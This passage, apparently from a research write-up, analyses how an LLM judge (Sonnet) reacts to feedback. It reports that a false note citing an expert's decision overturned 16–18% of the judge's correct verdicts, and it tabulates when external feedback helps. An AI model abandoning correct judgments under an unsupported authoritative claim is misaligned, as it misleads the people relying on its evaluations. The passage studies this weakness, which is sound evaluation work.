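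In most of these pairs, the summaries were paraphrases of equal quality, so the changes show instability but not lost accuracy. Writing down evidence first may also be less effective against an expert's claim. When Brown and colleagues required Sonnet to cite specific evidence for each requirement, the false note still overturned 16% of its correct verdicts, compared with 18% before.

### How reliable and independent feedback must be

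We can use Sonnet's two acceptance rates to roughly estimate when feedback helps. Suppose a judge is right on 900 of 1,000 items, and a second source gives a verdict on each. When the source disagrees, the judge switches 30% of the time if the source is right and 18% of the time if the source is wrong.

| Source | Judge's 100 errors it contradicts | Judge's 900 correct verdicts it contradicts | Repaired | Lost | Final accuracy |
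|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% accurate, independent errors | 99 | 9 | 30 | 2 | 92.8% |
| 90% accurate, independent errors | 90 | 90 | 27 | 16 | 91.1% |
| 90% accurate, mostly the same errors | 20 | 20 | 6 | 4 | 90.2% |
| 80% accurate, independent errors | 80 | 180 | 24 | 32 | 89.2% |

With these rates, an independent source has to be at least 84% accurate to help this judge. If the judge always followed the source, the source would need to be more accurate than the judge, so over 90%. Real acceptance rates would vary by judge and source, but the same calculation would apply.

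The more independent a source is of the judge, the more of the judge's errors it can catch. A source that is as accurate as the judge but makes mostly the same errors can correct very little, which may be why debates between copies of one model achieved nothing. Reliable feedback alone isn't enough. In the first row, the source catches 99 of the judge's 100 errors, but the judge accepts only 30 of these corrections. To benefit fully from a reference answer or a sound software test, a judge has to trust it more than an unsupported claim about what an expert decided.
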